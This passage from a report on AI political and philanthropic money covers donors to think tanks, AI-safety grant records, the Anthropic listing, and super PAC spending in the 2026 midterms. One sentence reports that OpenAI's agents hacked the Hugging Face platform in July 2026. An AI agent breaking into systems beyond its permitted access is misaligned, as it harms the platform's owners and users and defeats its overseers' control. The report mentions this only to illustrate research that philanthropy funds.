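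FAI therefore has money from both sides of the fight over state AI laws, with a16z and the Koch network on one side and Anthropic on the other. One of its fellows, David Cowan, has called the chipmaker Nvidia "a national security risk", according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Foundation for American Innovation*, an index to a blog's archive. That view would naturally lead to support for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which many people worried about advanced AI want. But this is only one fellow's remark, and Nvidia isn't among FAI's named supporters, so Cowan wasn't risking a known donor's money.

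The groups divide differently again over federal testing of AI. RDP's evidence that abundance groups favour the AI industry includes a post by Derek Kaufman, the founder of Inclusive Abundance. Kaufman endorsed more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops standards and tests for AI, to strengthen the government's capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, endorsed the same funding. Inclusive Abundance evidently wants the government to be able to examine AI systems as well as wanting data centres built quickly.

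### What a donor page proves

Think tanks' donor pages differ in how much they reveal. *Our Supporters*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with many corporate donors, lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and a donor called "Anonymous". The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says on its page only that its supporters "have included" the companies it names, so a16z might have given once, years ago, or every year since. FAI offers audited accounts on request, but accounts seldom explain what a donor hoped to get.

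A name on either page proves that the donor gave something, but not that the gift changed a position, because donors look for institutes that already agree with them. FAI's list includes Alphabet as well as Yelp and DuckDuckGo, which have long campaigned against Google's power in search, so FAI can't have adopted all three companies' views. To show that a gift bought a position, a critic would need FAI's statements from before and after the gift, or a grant agreement with conditions.

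## Grant records of the philanthropies that fund AI safety

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors but gives no amount. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $777,000 for FAI, about 4 per cent of the think tank's 2025 revenue.

The main AI safety philanthropies usually disclose more about individual grants than technology companies do about their gifts. The philanthropies' yearly totals are harder to interpret, because some show money promised rather than money paid, and one includes transfers between related organisations.

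### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the five main funders. Most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Facebook itself paid to launch the American Edge Project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that campaigns and makes grants. Elon Musk funded FLI's first grant programme, but its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made a large gift in 2021. FLI refuses money from Anthropic and all other AI companies, according to its *Finances* page.

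Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences, which pays for scientific research. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, makes both grants and investments. It invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, but the original source of its money is unclear.

### Promises, payments and transfers

| Funder | Latest yearly figure | What the figure counts |
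|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn expected in 2026; $351m in 2025 | Commitments, some covering several years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3m in 2025 | Recommended grants, some of which depend on matching gifts |
| Future of Life Institute | $26.7m in 2025 | Grants only; total spending was $46.2m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30m in 2025 | Grants for AI and other causes |
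| Schmidt Sciences | Over $10m in 2025 | The first 27 projects of its AI safety programme |

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's AI commitments grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it is "on track to commit over $1 billion" in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

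A commitment can take years to pay out. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants add about $138 million to Coefficient's commitments, but if it pays them in equal yearly instalments, it will pay about $58 million a year. Its AI payments in 2026 could therefore be well below $1 billion.

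Separately from its AI commitment, Coefficient has committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which directs money to cost-effective programmes that save and improve lives (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Smith reported that Coefficient would give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The AI and GiveWell commitments would use up all of that, leaving nothing for biosecurity or animal welfare, so the GiveWell money presumably covers more than one year.

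The Survival and Flourishing Fund distinguishes pledged money from paid money more clearly than the other funders do. Of the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025, recipients had already received $6.15 million when it announced the results. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere by a deadline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, could receive up to $1.39 million, one dollar for each dollar it raised.

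The yearly round may not include all of Tallinn's giving, because in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also had a committee that made grants without applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The fund estimated that its 2026 rounds would total $20 million to $40 million, so it did not expect growth like Coefficient's.

Most of FLI's income is a transfer within its own group of organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that in 2025 it received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, and $36,821 in all other contributions. FLI describes part of Buterin's 2021 gift as an endowment, so Lightcone's money probably came from that gift rather than from new donors. Adding Lightcone's grant to FLI's own grants would count much of the same money twice.

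The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made $7.3 million in grants in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and $26.7 million in 2025. The 2025 accounts don't name the recipients, some of which could be FLI's sister organisations. FLI's tax return for 2025 should show whether they are, because charities have to list their larger grants.

Macroscopic offers up to $100 million a year, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*. But that sum includes investments, which may earn the money back, and some of it is for animal welfare. The $30 million in grants is the better figure to compare with other philanthropies' grants, though it also covers more than AI safety.

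### Research, training and advocacy

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient also funds training and workspaces for researchers. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a typical smaller grant, $1.65 million in March 2025 for general support of a London research centre.

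The $1 billion covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (developing people and organisations). That list doesn't include policy, although Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The figure therefore seems to exclude most policy grants, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much Coefficient spends on policy.

Schmidt Sciences funds technical work. Its first 27 projects develop methods for testing and evaluating AI systems, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Its 2026 call for proposals, which appears in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, sought research on why safety training fails when a model faces unfamiliar conditions or pressure.

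FLI spends more on reaching the public. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, about an eighth of its total spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. That work produced a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Other safety groups, such as ControlAI, now pay popular video makers to reach the wider public. One episode of the YouTube show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views.

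### One round of grants, sorted by purpose

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant list is detailed enough to estimate how much money went towards influencing American policy. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator and could adjust the results. The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is keen to fund, so the list doesn't represent the evaluators' average opinion.

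Every grant on the list is for general support, so, as with the Koch network's grants, the money is not tied to particular work. The estimate therefore classifies organisations rather than grants. It counts an organisation's whole grant if one of the organisation's main activities is changing US federal or state policy, or informing the people who make it. It excludes policy institutes that work mainly on Britain, Europe or the United Nations.

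| Type of recipient | Organisations | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy on US policy | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, Secure AI Project | $3.3m | 10% |
| US policy research | FAI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $2.4m | 7% |
| Other work aimed partly at US policymakers | AI Futures Project, MIRI, Palisade Research, Civic AI Security Program, Center for Humane Technology, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $6.0m | 17% |
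| Training and fellowships | MATS, PIBBSS, AI Safety Camp, ILINA, FABRIC | $2.0m | 6% |
| Everything else, much of it technical research | About 70 other entries | $20.7m | 60% |

By this rule, up to 34 per cent of the round, or $11.7 million, paid for influence on US policy. The strictest count, which includes only the advocacy groups, gives 10 per cent. The true share is probably between the two, because groups such as the AI Futures Project and Palisade also do research that would be useful even if legislators never read it. Counting half of their money, and all the money for advocacy and policy research, gives 25 per cent, or about $8.7 million.

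Some of the classifications are debatable. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which received $783,000, doesn't count because it supports reporting rather than a policy. Including it would raise the upper figure to 36 per cent. About $3.2 million of the $11.7 million was in matching pledges, so the recipients may not have received all of it.

The range is still much narrower than the one for the Koch network, because most of Tallinn's recipients work on little besides AI. But the 25 per cent applies only to one donor's grants in one year. Coefficient committed ten times as much in 2025 and could divide its money quite differently.

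### Why the grants can't simply become campaign money

Most of this money could not be spent on elections even if the donors wanted it to be, because the law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. The ban also covers the charities that sponsor donor-advised funds.

Tax law also limits how much a charity of FLI's size can lobby. If FLI chose the tax code's numerical test, it could spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, or about 2 per cent of its 2025 spending. Private foundations face a stricter rule and generally owe a penalty tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying.

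As with the Koch network's grants, charitable money can still support lobbying indirectly. If it pays for a group's research, the group can spend more of its other income on lobbying.

Wealthy donors can also fund lobbying groups directly if they give up the tax deduction. The 2025 list names Tallinn himself, rather than a foundation, as the source of every grant. One grant gave $772,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, more than twice the $310,000 that the fund reportedly spent on lobbying that year. That grant was about 2 per cent of the round.

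Some of these donors can fund lobbying more easily than election spending. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections, which rules out Macroscopic and, unless he is a permanent US resident, Tallinn. Moskovitz and Tuna can spend their own money on elections. The limits on charities didn't apply to Anthropic's gifts to Public First because Anthropic is a company.

### The money expected from AI shares

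Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees will also have shares to give.

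If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year, they would distribute about $11 billion. A tenth of that $11 billion would match what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. However, nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for the money. The founders promised to "give away" the shares, which doesn't necessarily mean giving all of them to charities. They could also spend the remaining 20 per cent on politics.

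The best-known estimate for the whole industry is in Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), written six months before Anthropic's listing. It put new philanthropic assets at about $370 billion and yearly giving at $37 billion or more. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, used a rounder figure of about $40 billion a year in speaking with Smith.

More than half of the $370 billion is the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which Ransohoff valued at about $220 billion. That stake should not be counted as money for the campaign for regulation, because OpenAI supported the moratorium on state laws and its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future. Berger said, however, that the foundation shares Coefficient's interest in making society resilient to AI.

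Both yearly estimates also assume that donors will spend about 10 per cent of their assets a year. Private foundations have to pay out only 5 per cent, and the total would halve if donors gave at that rate. Donor-advised funds have no yearly minimum. Fortune (2026) reported that these funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it in a typical year. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* raises a more basic doubt about whether founders and employees will honour promises they made before their companies listed.

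The fall in AI shares late in 2026 makes the estimates less certain. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* that Anthropic's shares fell more than 6 per cent in early trading the day after the listing. A 6 per cent fall from the offer price would cut the founders' pledge by almost $7 billion, several times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even if the shares lost half their value, the pledge would still be worth $56 billion.

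Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the share price then will matter more than the price in November. Barmann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that OpenAI has delayed its own listing, probably until 2027. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* had already warned that the estimates depended on two volatile companies and that the range of outcomes was much wider than the figure of $40 billion a year implied.

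A long slump could also hurt groups that never receive a share. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand now, partly because it expects new donors. If those donors come late or give less than expected, the grantees may have payrolls that existing funders don't want to support alone.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Donors who hold AI shares have a financial interest in the rules their grantees study or promote. This applies to older funders as well as to Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Schmidt among the participants. Macroscopic invested too. The announcement doesn't show who still held shares when the company listed, but these investments make it harder to separate philanthropic money from commercial money.

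Rules that slowed all advanced AI would probably lower the value of the donors' Anthropic shares, but rules that were harder for Anthropic's rivals to meet could raise it. A donor who cared only about the value of those shares might therefore support moderate regulation and oppose a halt to development. FLI, which refuses AI companies' money, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

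Someone who has promised to give away most of their shares has less to gain personally from a higher share price, but the charities that hope to receive the money would still benefit. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Groups that expect gifts from Anthropic's staff may also hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

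Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". One of its grantees, Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation is a good example of the work philanthropy can fund, but it is weak evidence that Coefficient is independent of Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

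## Election filings from the 2026 campaign

Most of the money that AI interests spent on the 2026 midterms came from companies, executives and employees, who gave it to super PACs or to the social welfare nonprofits that work with them. Super PACs report large independent expenditures (spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign) within days, far sooner than tax returns appear. Published totals for the same election still differ by tens of millions of dollars.

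### The Fairshake model

In the 2024 elections, the cryptocurrency industry spent tens of millions of dollars through a super PAC called Fairshake. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Fairshake built a very large fund, spent it on allies and possible allies in both parties, and punished candidates who wanted stricter rules. Fairshake has a lead committee and separate arms for Republicans and Democrats. Its advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's project for tracking technology money in politics.

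Such a fund can influence politicians even when the money is unspent. A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may avoid the subject. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi for *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that he began donating to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared that "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would silence the others. Spending figures therefore understate such a network's influence, though nobody can count the politicians who kept quiet out of fear.

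Leading the Future, the largest pro-innovation network, closely followed Fairshake's plan and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission, which have little in common except their donors and their position on AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Koltai found that one of the network's advertisements praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

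The two networks' spending against candidates was less bipartisan than their spending in support of candidates. By mid-2026, Fairshake's network had spent $13.4 million against Democrats in this election cycle, and Leading the Future's had spent $8 million. Neither had spent anything against a Republican.

### Leading the Future's donors and its cash

Almost all the network's disclosed money came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, according to Gage. These gifts made up 99 per cent of the $75.8 million that the lead committee and its two arms had raised by mid-2026. All other donors, including the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, therefore gave the super PACs less than $1 million in total.

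The network has announced much larger sums. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, later put its funds at about $125 million, and by April 2026 said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two things probably explain most of the difference. The announced total covered affiliated groups, including the nonprofit Build American AI, which doesn't publish its donors, and it may also have included promised donations. Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but withdrew it, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

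That withdrawal came at a bad time for the network. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no donations between July and September. Building the Future, a newer pro-data-centre super PAC in the network, also reported none. Conway's spokesman said in October that Conway regretted giving money to the operation.

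The network spent about $36 million on federal candidates. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That leaves roughly $20 million of the $75.8 million unexplained, some of which must have gone on staff, research and other running costs. The filings give few details, partly because the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis.

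One common estimate of the network's cash is too high because it counts only independent expenditures as spending. In mid-2026, Citation Needed subtracted those expenditures from the network's receipts and calculated that it had $51.2 million available. According to Curi, Leading the Future still held just over $31 million in cash at the end of June, though the arms may have held a little more.

### Meta's committees in the states

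Meta built its own operation instead of joining Leading the Future. It says it uses four organisations to support state candidates who share its policy priorities. They are Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, American Technology Excellence Project, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. All four are "527" organisations, named after a section of the tax code. They concentrate on state races and report to the tax authority or to state regulators, so they don't appear in the usual trackers of federal election spending.

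Meta had put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into the California committee, but neither committee had spent anything by 22 June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a filing-by-filing log that runs to that date. The two active committees had spent $1.9 million on state races in Texas and Illinois. Most of that was in Texas, where Forge the Future took in $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million in the first quarter, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*.

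The $1.9 million Meta had spent by late June was therefore less than 3 per cent of the roughly $68 million in these funds, though its total by November could be much higher. A state strategy makes sense for a company that opposes state AI laws, especially while Congress hesitates to preempt them. State races are also much cheaper than federal ones, and $20 million would be a large sum in elections for the California legislature.

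Other AI groups on both sides were spending on state elections by August, as Chenoweth reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Some of that support doesn't appear in election filings. In May Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and promoted them through issue ads from its nonprofit, which didn't disclose the cost. Public First did something similar for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee a year after she helped negotiate the failed compromise on the moratorium.

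### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence, and it has the same structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, run both PACs. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit above them.

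Anthropic's gifts exceed the $26.8 million that Public First's super PACs spent on candidates, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. *i built a nonpartisan tracker for ai pac spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first $20 million as restricted to education and public awareness.

If the nonprofit kept to those terms, other people paid for the super PACs' advertising. The named donors gave far too little to cover it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, a researcher at the company, gave $100,000 to each arm. Most of the rest probably came from Public First Action's other, unnamed donors, who had given it about $30 million by June. That would roughly cover the $26.8 million spent on candidates and the $4.3 million that the network's super PACs passed to other committees.

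Public First Action would have had to pay for some public education anyway, so Anthropic's money let it spend more of its other income on candidates. The restriction therefore matters less than it appears to, but it would still be a mistake to add the $40 million to the super PACs' spending.

Public First's filings are also easy to misread. In mid-2026, Citation Needed listed the group's three super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. The reporting schedule probably explains the gap. The committees had to report their advertising for the June primaries almost at once, but they could wait until the next periodic report to disclose the donations that paid for it.

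Anthropic also has a conventional company PAC, AnthroPAC, which had given $62,000 to campaigns by November. Federal law prohibits companies from donating to federal candidates, so these PACs donate employees' money instead. Google's PAC gave $893,000, Amazon's $859,000 and Microsoft's $587,000, according to *AI & data centers* from PaidForPolitics, a site that compiles federal filings. These sums are tiny compared with the super PACs', and company PACs support candidates for many reasons besides AI.

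### Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and smaller donors

Two other groups that spent money in the name of AI safety are populist. Guardrails Alliance draws on workers in the AI industry and on two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. By mid-October it had raised $11.7 million across its super PAC and nonprofit, but had spent only $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

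Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending that month, aimed at Republicans in close races. The group is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Guardrails also attacked one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Leading the Future had backed. Some Democrats complained that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

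Guardrails wants AI money to hurt the candidates who receive it. If that works, it would reverse Fairshake's strategy, because a large industry donation would give opponents a reason to attack. Guardrails' executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the election would test whether those candidates lost and whether people saw the money as a central reason.

Individual donors matter more on the safety side than the super PAC figures suggest. Curi reported that safety groups and individuals had spent $48 million by mid-October, a total that includes gifts from researchers at AI companies such as OpenAI, whose president financed Leading the Future. Leading the Future's donors are a few very rich people.

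### New York's 12th District

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York assemblyman who once worked for Palantir, co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, tried to defeat him, and Public First's Jobs and Democracy defended him. Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

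Sources agree that Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores, but differ on how much Public First spent supporting him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, and subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million in support. PaidForPolitics and Stan put the support at about $15 million.

Citation Needed's mid-year figures favour a number nearer the top of that range. Public First had by then spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats. The filing-by-filing log shows that about $1.2 million of its earlier spending went to three other Democrats, which leaves around $14.4 million for Bores if it supported nobody else. Jobs and Democracy filed many reports in the last days of the race, so one source may have missed a late filing or another may have counted an amended one twice. (In March the same committee had filed $1 million of spending against an Illinois candidate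 and later amended it to zero.)

The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, also pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). If Larsen spent all of it, total support for Bores was between $16.6 million and $18.5 million, at least twice what Think Big spent against him.

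Those totals give a misleading impression of the campaign, because Jobs and Democracy spent much of its money at the very end. The log's running totals for the two committees show how late it caught up:

| Date of log entry | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | $3.98m | $2.98m |
| 5 June | $6.3m | $3.49m |
| 13 June | $6.80m | $5.70m |
| 17 June | $7.81m | $6.85m |
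| 19 June | $8.15m | $8.33m |
| 22 June | $8.1m | $10.8m |

The primary was on 23 June. For most of the race Think Big outspent Jobs and Democracy, which drew ahead only in the last week. Advertising that late probably reached some people who had already voted or made up their minds. Brown and colleagues had by 17 June counted more than $10 million in support from groups partly funded by Anthropic, so allied groups may have narrowed the gap earlier.

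Bores, an author of a state AI law, lost his race for Congress to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Trackers that score results by whether the opposed candidate lost, as Citation Needed does under "Goal achieved?", will still count this as a success for Leading the Future.

The spending may still have discouraged other legislators from regulating AI, as Bores had warned it would, since $8.2 million is a frightening sum for most of them. But anyone considering a similar bill could see that a rival network was willing to spend even more to defend the sponsor. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The primary accounted for almost a quarter of Leading the Future's spending on candidates and about half of Public First's.

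### Why the federal totals differ

Gage gives the most quoted comparison, from the publication Transformer's tracker. By 6 November, pro-innovation super PACs had spent $27.9 million and those on the other side $44.4 million, a total of $72.3 million. According to Stan, White's tracker showed $79 million in total across 68 House and Senate seats at about the same date.

The $27.9 million figure is almost certainly too low. In mid-October Hashim, who edits Transformer, wrote that Leading the Future's network had spent $28.4 million, including the $8.2 million against Bores. The network kept spending after that, so its total should have been well above $28.4 million by November.

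PaidForPolitics reports that Leading the Future spent $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them, or $36.0 million in total after rounding. The $27.9 million in Gage's comparison therefore appears to include only the network's support for candidates and omit its spending against Bores. Adding that spending back gives a total of $80.5 million, within 2 per cent of White's figure.

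| Count | Pro-innovation | Safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, 6 November, from Gage | $27.9m | $44.4m | $72.3m |
| The same, with spending against Bores added | $36.1m | $44.4m | $80.5m |
| White's tracker, from Stan | – | – | $79m |
| PaidForPolitics, 11 November | $36.0m | $26.8m | $62.8m |

The remaining disagreement is about which committees to count. On the side of stronger regulation, PaidForPolitics includes only Public First's three super PACs. Transformer's $44.4 million also covers Guardrails Alliance and other allied committees, which could easily account for the $17.6 million difference. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its staff choose the committees using filings, news reports and company disclosures, so another editor could reasonably choose different ones. If the tracker also left out opposition spending on this side, the true figure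 would be higher than $44.4 million.

Which side spent more on federal candidates depends on which committees are counted. Leading the Future spent about $9 million more than Public First, but the wider group of committees that favour safeguards spent about $8 million more than the pro-innovation side. The second comparison treats the populists as allies of Public First. The populists and Public First shared an opponent, but they disagree about what is wrong with AI.

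The choice of committees also affects figures for individual candidates. PaidForPolitics shows $2.3 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, all from American Mission. Gage cites federal filings that show $3.2 million and press reports that give $4.8 million. Part of the gap must be spending by Building the Future, which PaidForPolitics doesn't list and which had spent $400,000 on Graham by mid-October. The $36 million figure for the pro-innovation side is therefore slightly too low.

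Pro-innovation groups gave $47.0 million to other political committees, most of it presumably from Leading the Future to its own arms. Adding that to the $36 million the arms spent would count the same dollars twice. But excluding all transfers would leave out money given to outside groups, such as another $3 million that Public First gave in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047.

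*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, says that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the election. The $75 million from Leading the Future's three main gifts, Anthropic's $40 million and the $68 million in Meta's committees add up to about that much. A total like this counts everything donors gave, including money that Anthropic barred from elections and money that had not been spent. It also combines donors who want opposite policies, so it is a poor measure of either side's strength.

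None of the AI totals includes the super PAC of the Koch network's Americans for Prosperity. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action* reports that it spent $104.9 million on House and Senate races and lists Koch, Inc. and Stand Together among its biggest donors. That is more than all the AI committees spent together. The group wants to override state AI laws, but it supports Republicans for many reasons, and its spending would probably have been much the same if Congress had never discussed AI. Leaving it out is therefore the better choice, although the totals then omit a powerful ally of the pro-innovation side.

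Some of these figures may still change because the committees' post-election reports, which cover the last weeks of the campaign, were due on 3 December. Early coverage focused on President Trump's super PAC, which spent $471 million and had almost nothing left, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). Leading the Future had just over $20 million left in early November, before the post-election reports. Those reports should also list who gave to Building the Future after September. They are unlikely to change the candidate totals much, since super PACs had already reported most of that spending during the campaign.

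### Results in a Democratic year

Both networks spent most of their money before the general election. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about four fifths of their total. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

It lost all three competitive races that Gage identifies: Graham's in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. All three of its candidates were Republicans. The Democrats Public First supported won, including Wiener and the challengers Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, but most of its Republicans lost. The populists had the best record, as every candidate they opposed lost. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so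 they had ten different targets.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a candidate's party predicts these results better than the donor does, so the results are not a reliable measure of AI money's influence. In Florida's 25th District, for instance, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The candidate's party also explains why Leading the Future did badly in South Carolina.

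Groups unconnected to AI show the same pattern on a far larger scale. SLF PAC, a Republican group, spent $345.1 million on Senate races, but only 3 per cent of it went to the winning side. WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart, spent $281.5 million and won every race that had been called, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm, backed the winner with just 22 per cent of its $72.5 million, which was no better than the results of the groups that copied Fairshake's model.

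A group can also easily raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. PaidForPolitics calculates that 69 per cent of Leading the Future's general election money in called races backed the winner, but much of that money went to safe seats. Spending there may earn the gratitude of a member of Congress without changing who holds the seat. Measuring the effect of the advertising would require comparing these candidates with others of the same party in similar districts, and there were too few close races for a precise answer.

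Gomez's defeat is the most interesting general election result because a national swing to the Democrats can't explain why a Democrat lost. Guardrails had opposed Gomez partly to show that industry support could be a liability. But the loss could also have other causes, such as a strong opponent or local discontent. The South Carolina result is weaker evidence that industry support can hurt a candidate. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won, but Republicans lost almost every competitive race that year.

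## Money whose source is hidden, on both sides

Leading the Future and Public First each combine super PACs, which must name their donors, with a nonprofit that doesn't have to. Each camp accuses the other of hiding money, but the accusations involve different kinds of secrecy. A group may conceal who gave the money, how much they gave, or what it was for, or it may not tell the people it is trying to persuade who is paying.

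An organisation can answer the first three questions in its filings and still fail the fourth, because few people who watch an advertisement look up the organisation's tax return.

The accusers often have a stake in the dispute too. An outlet's funding matters more when its conclusion depends on its own judgment than when anyone can check the same public filing.

### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

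The best-documented complaint about Leading the Future is about how it spent its money rather than who provided it. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the network's two arms, American Mission and Think Big, were hiding whom they paid. American Mission had sent about 94 per cent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had sent 97 per cent to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network.

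The complaint covered about $10.6 million. By late October, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis.

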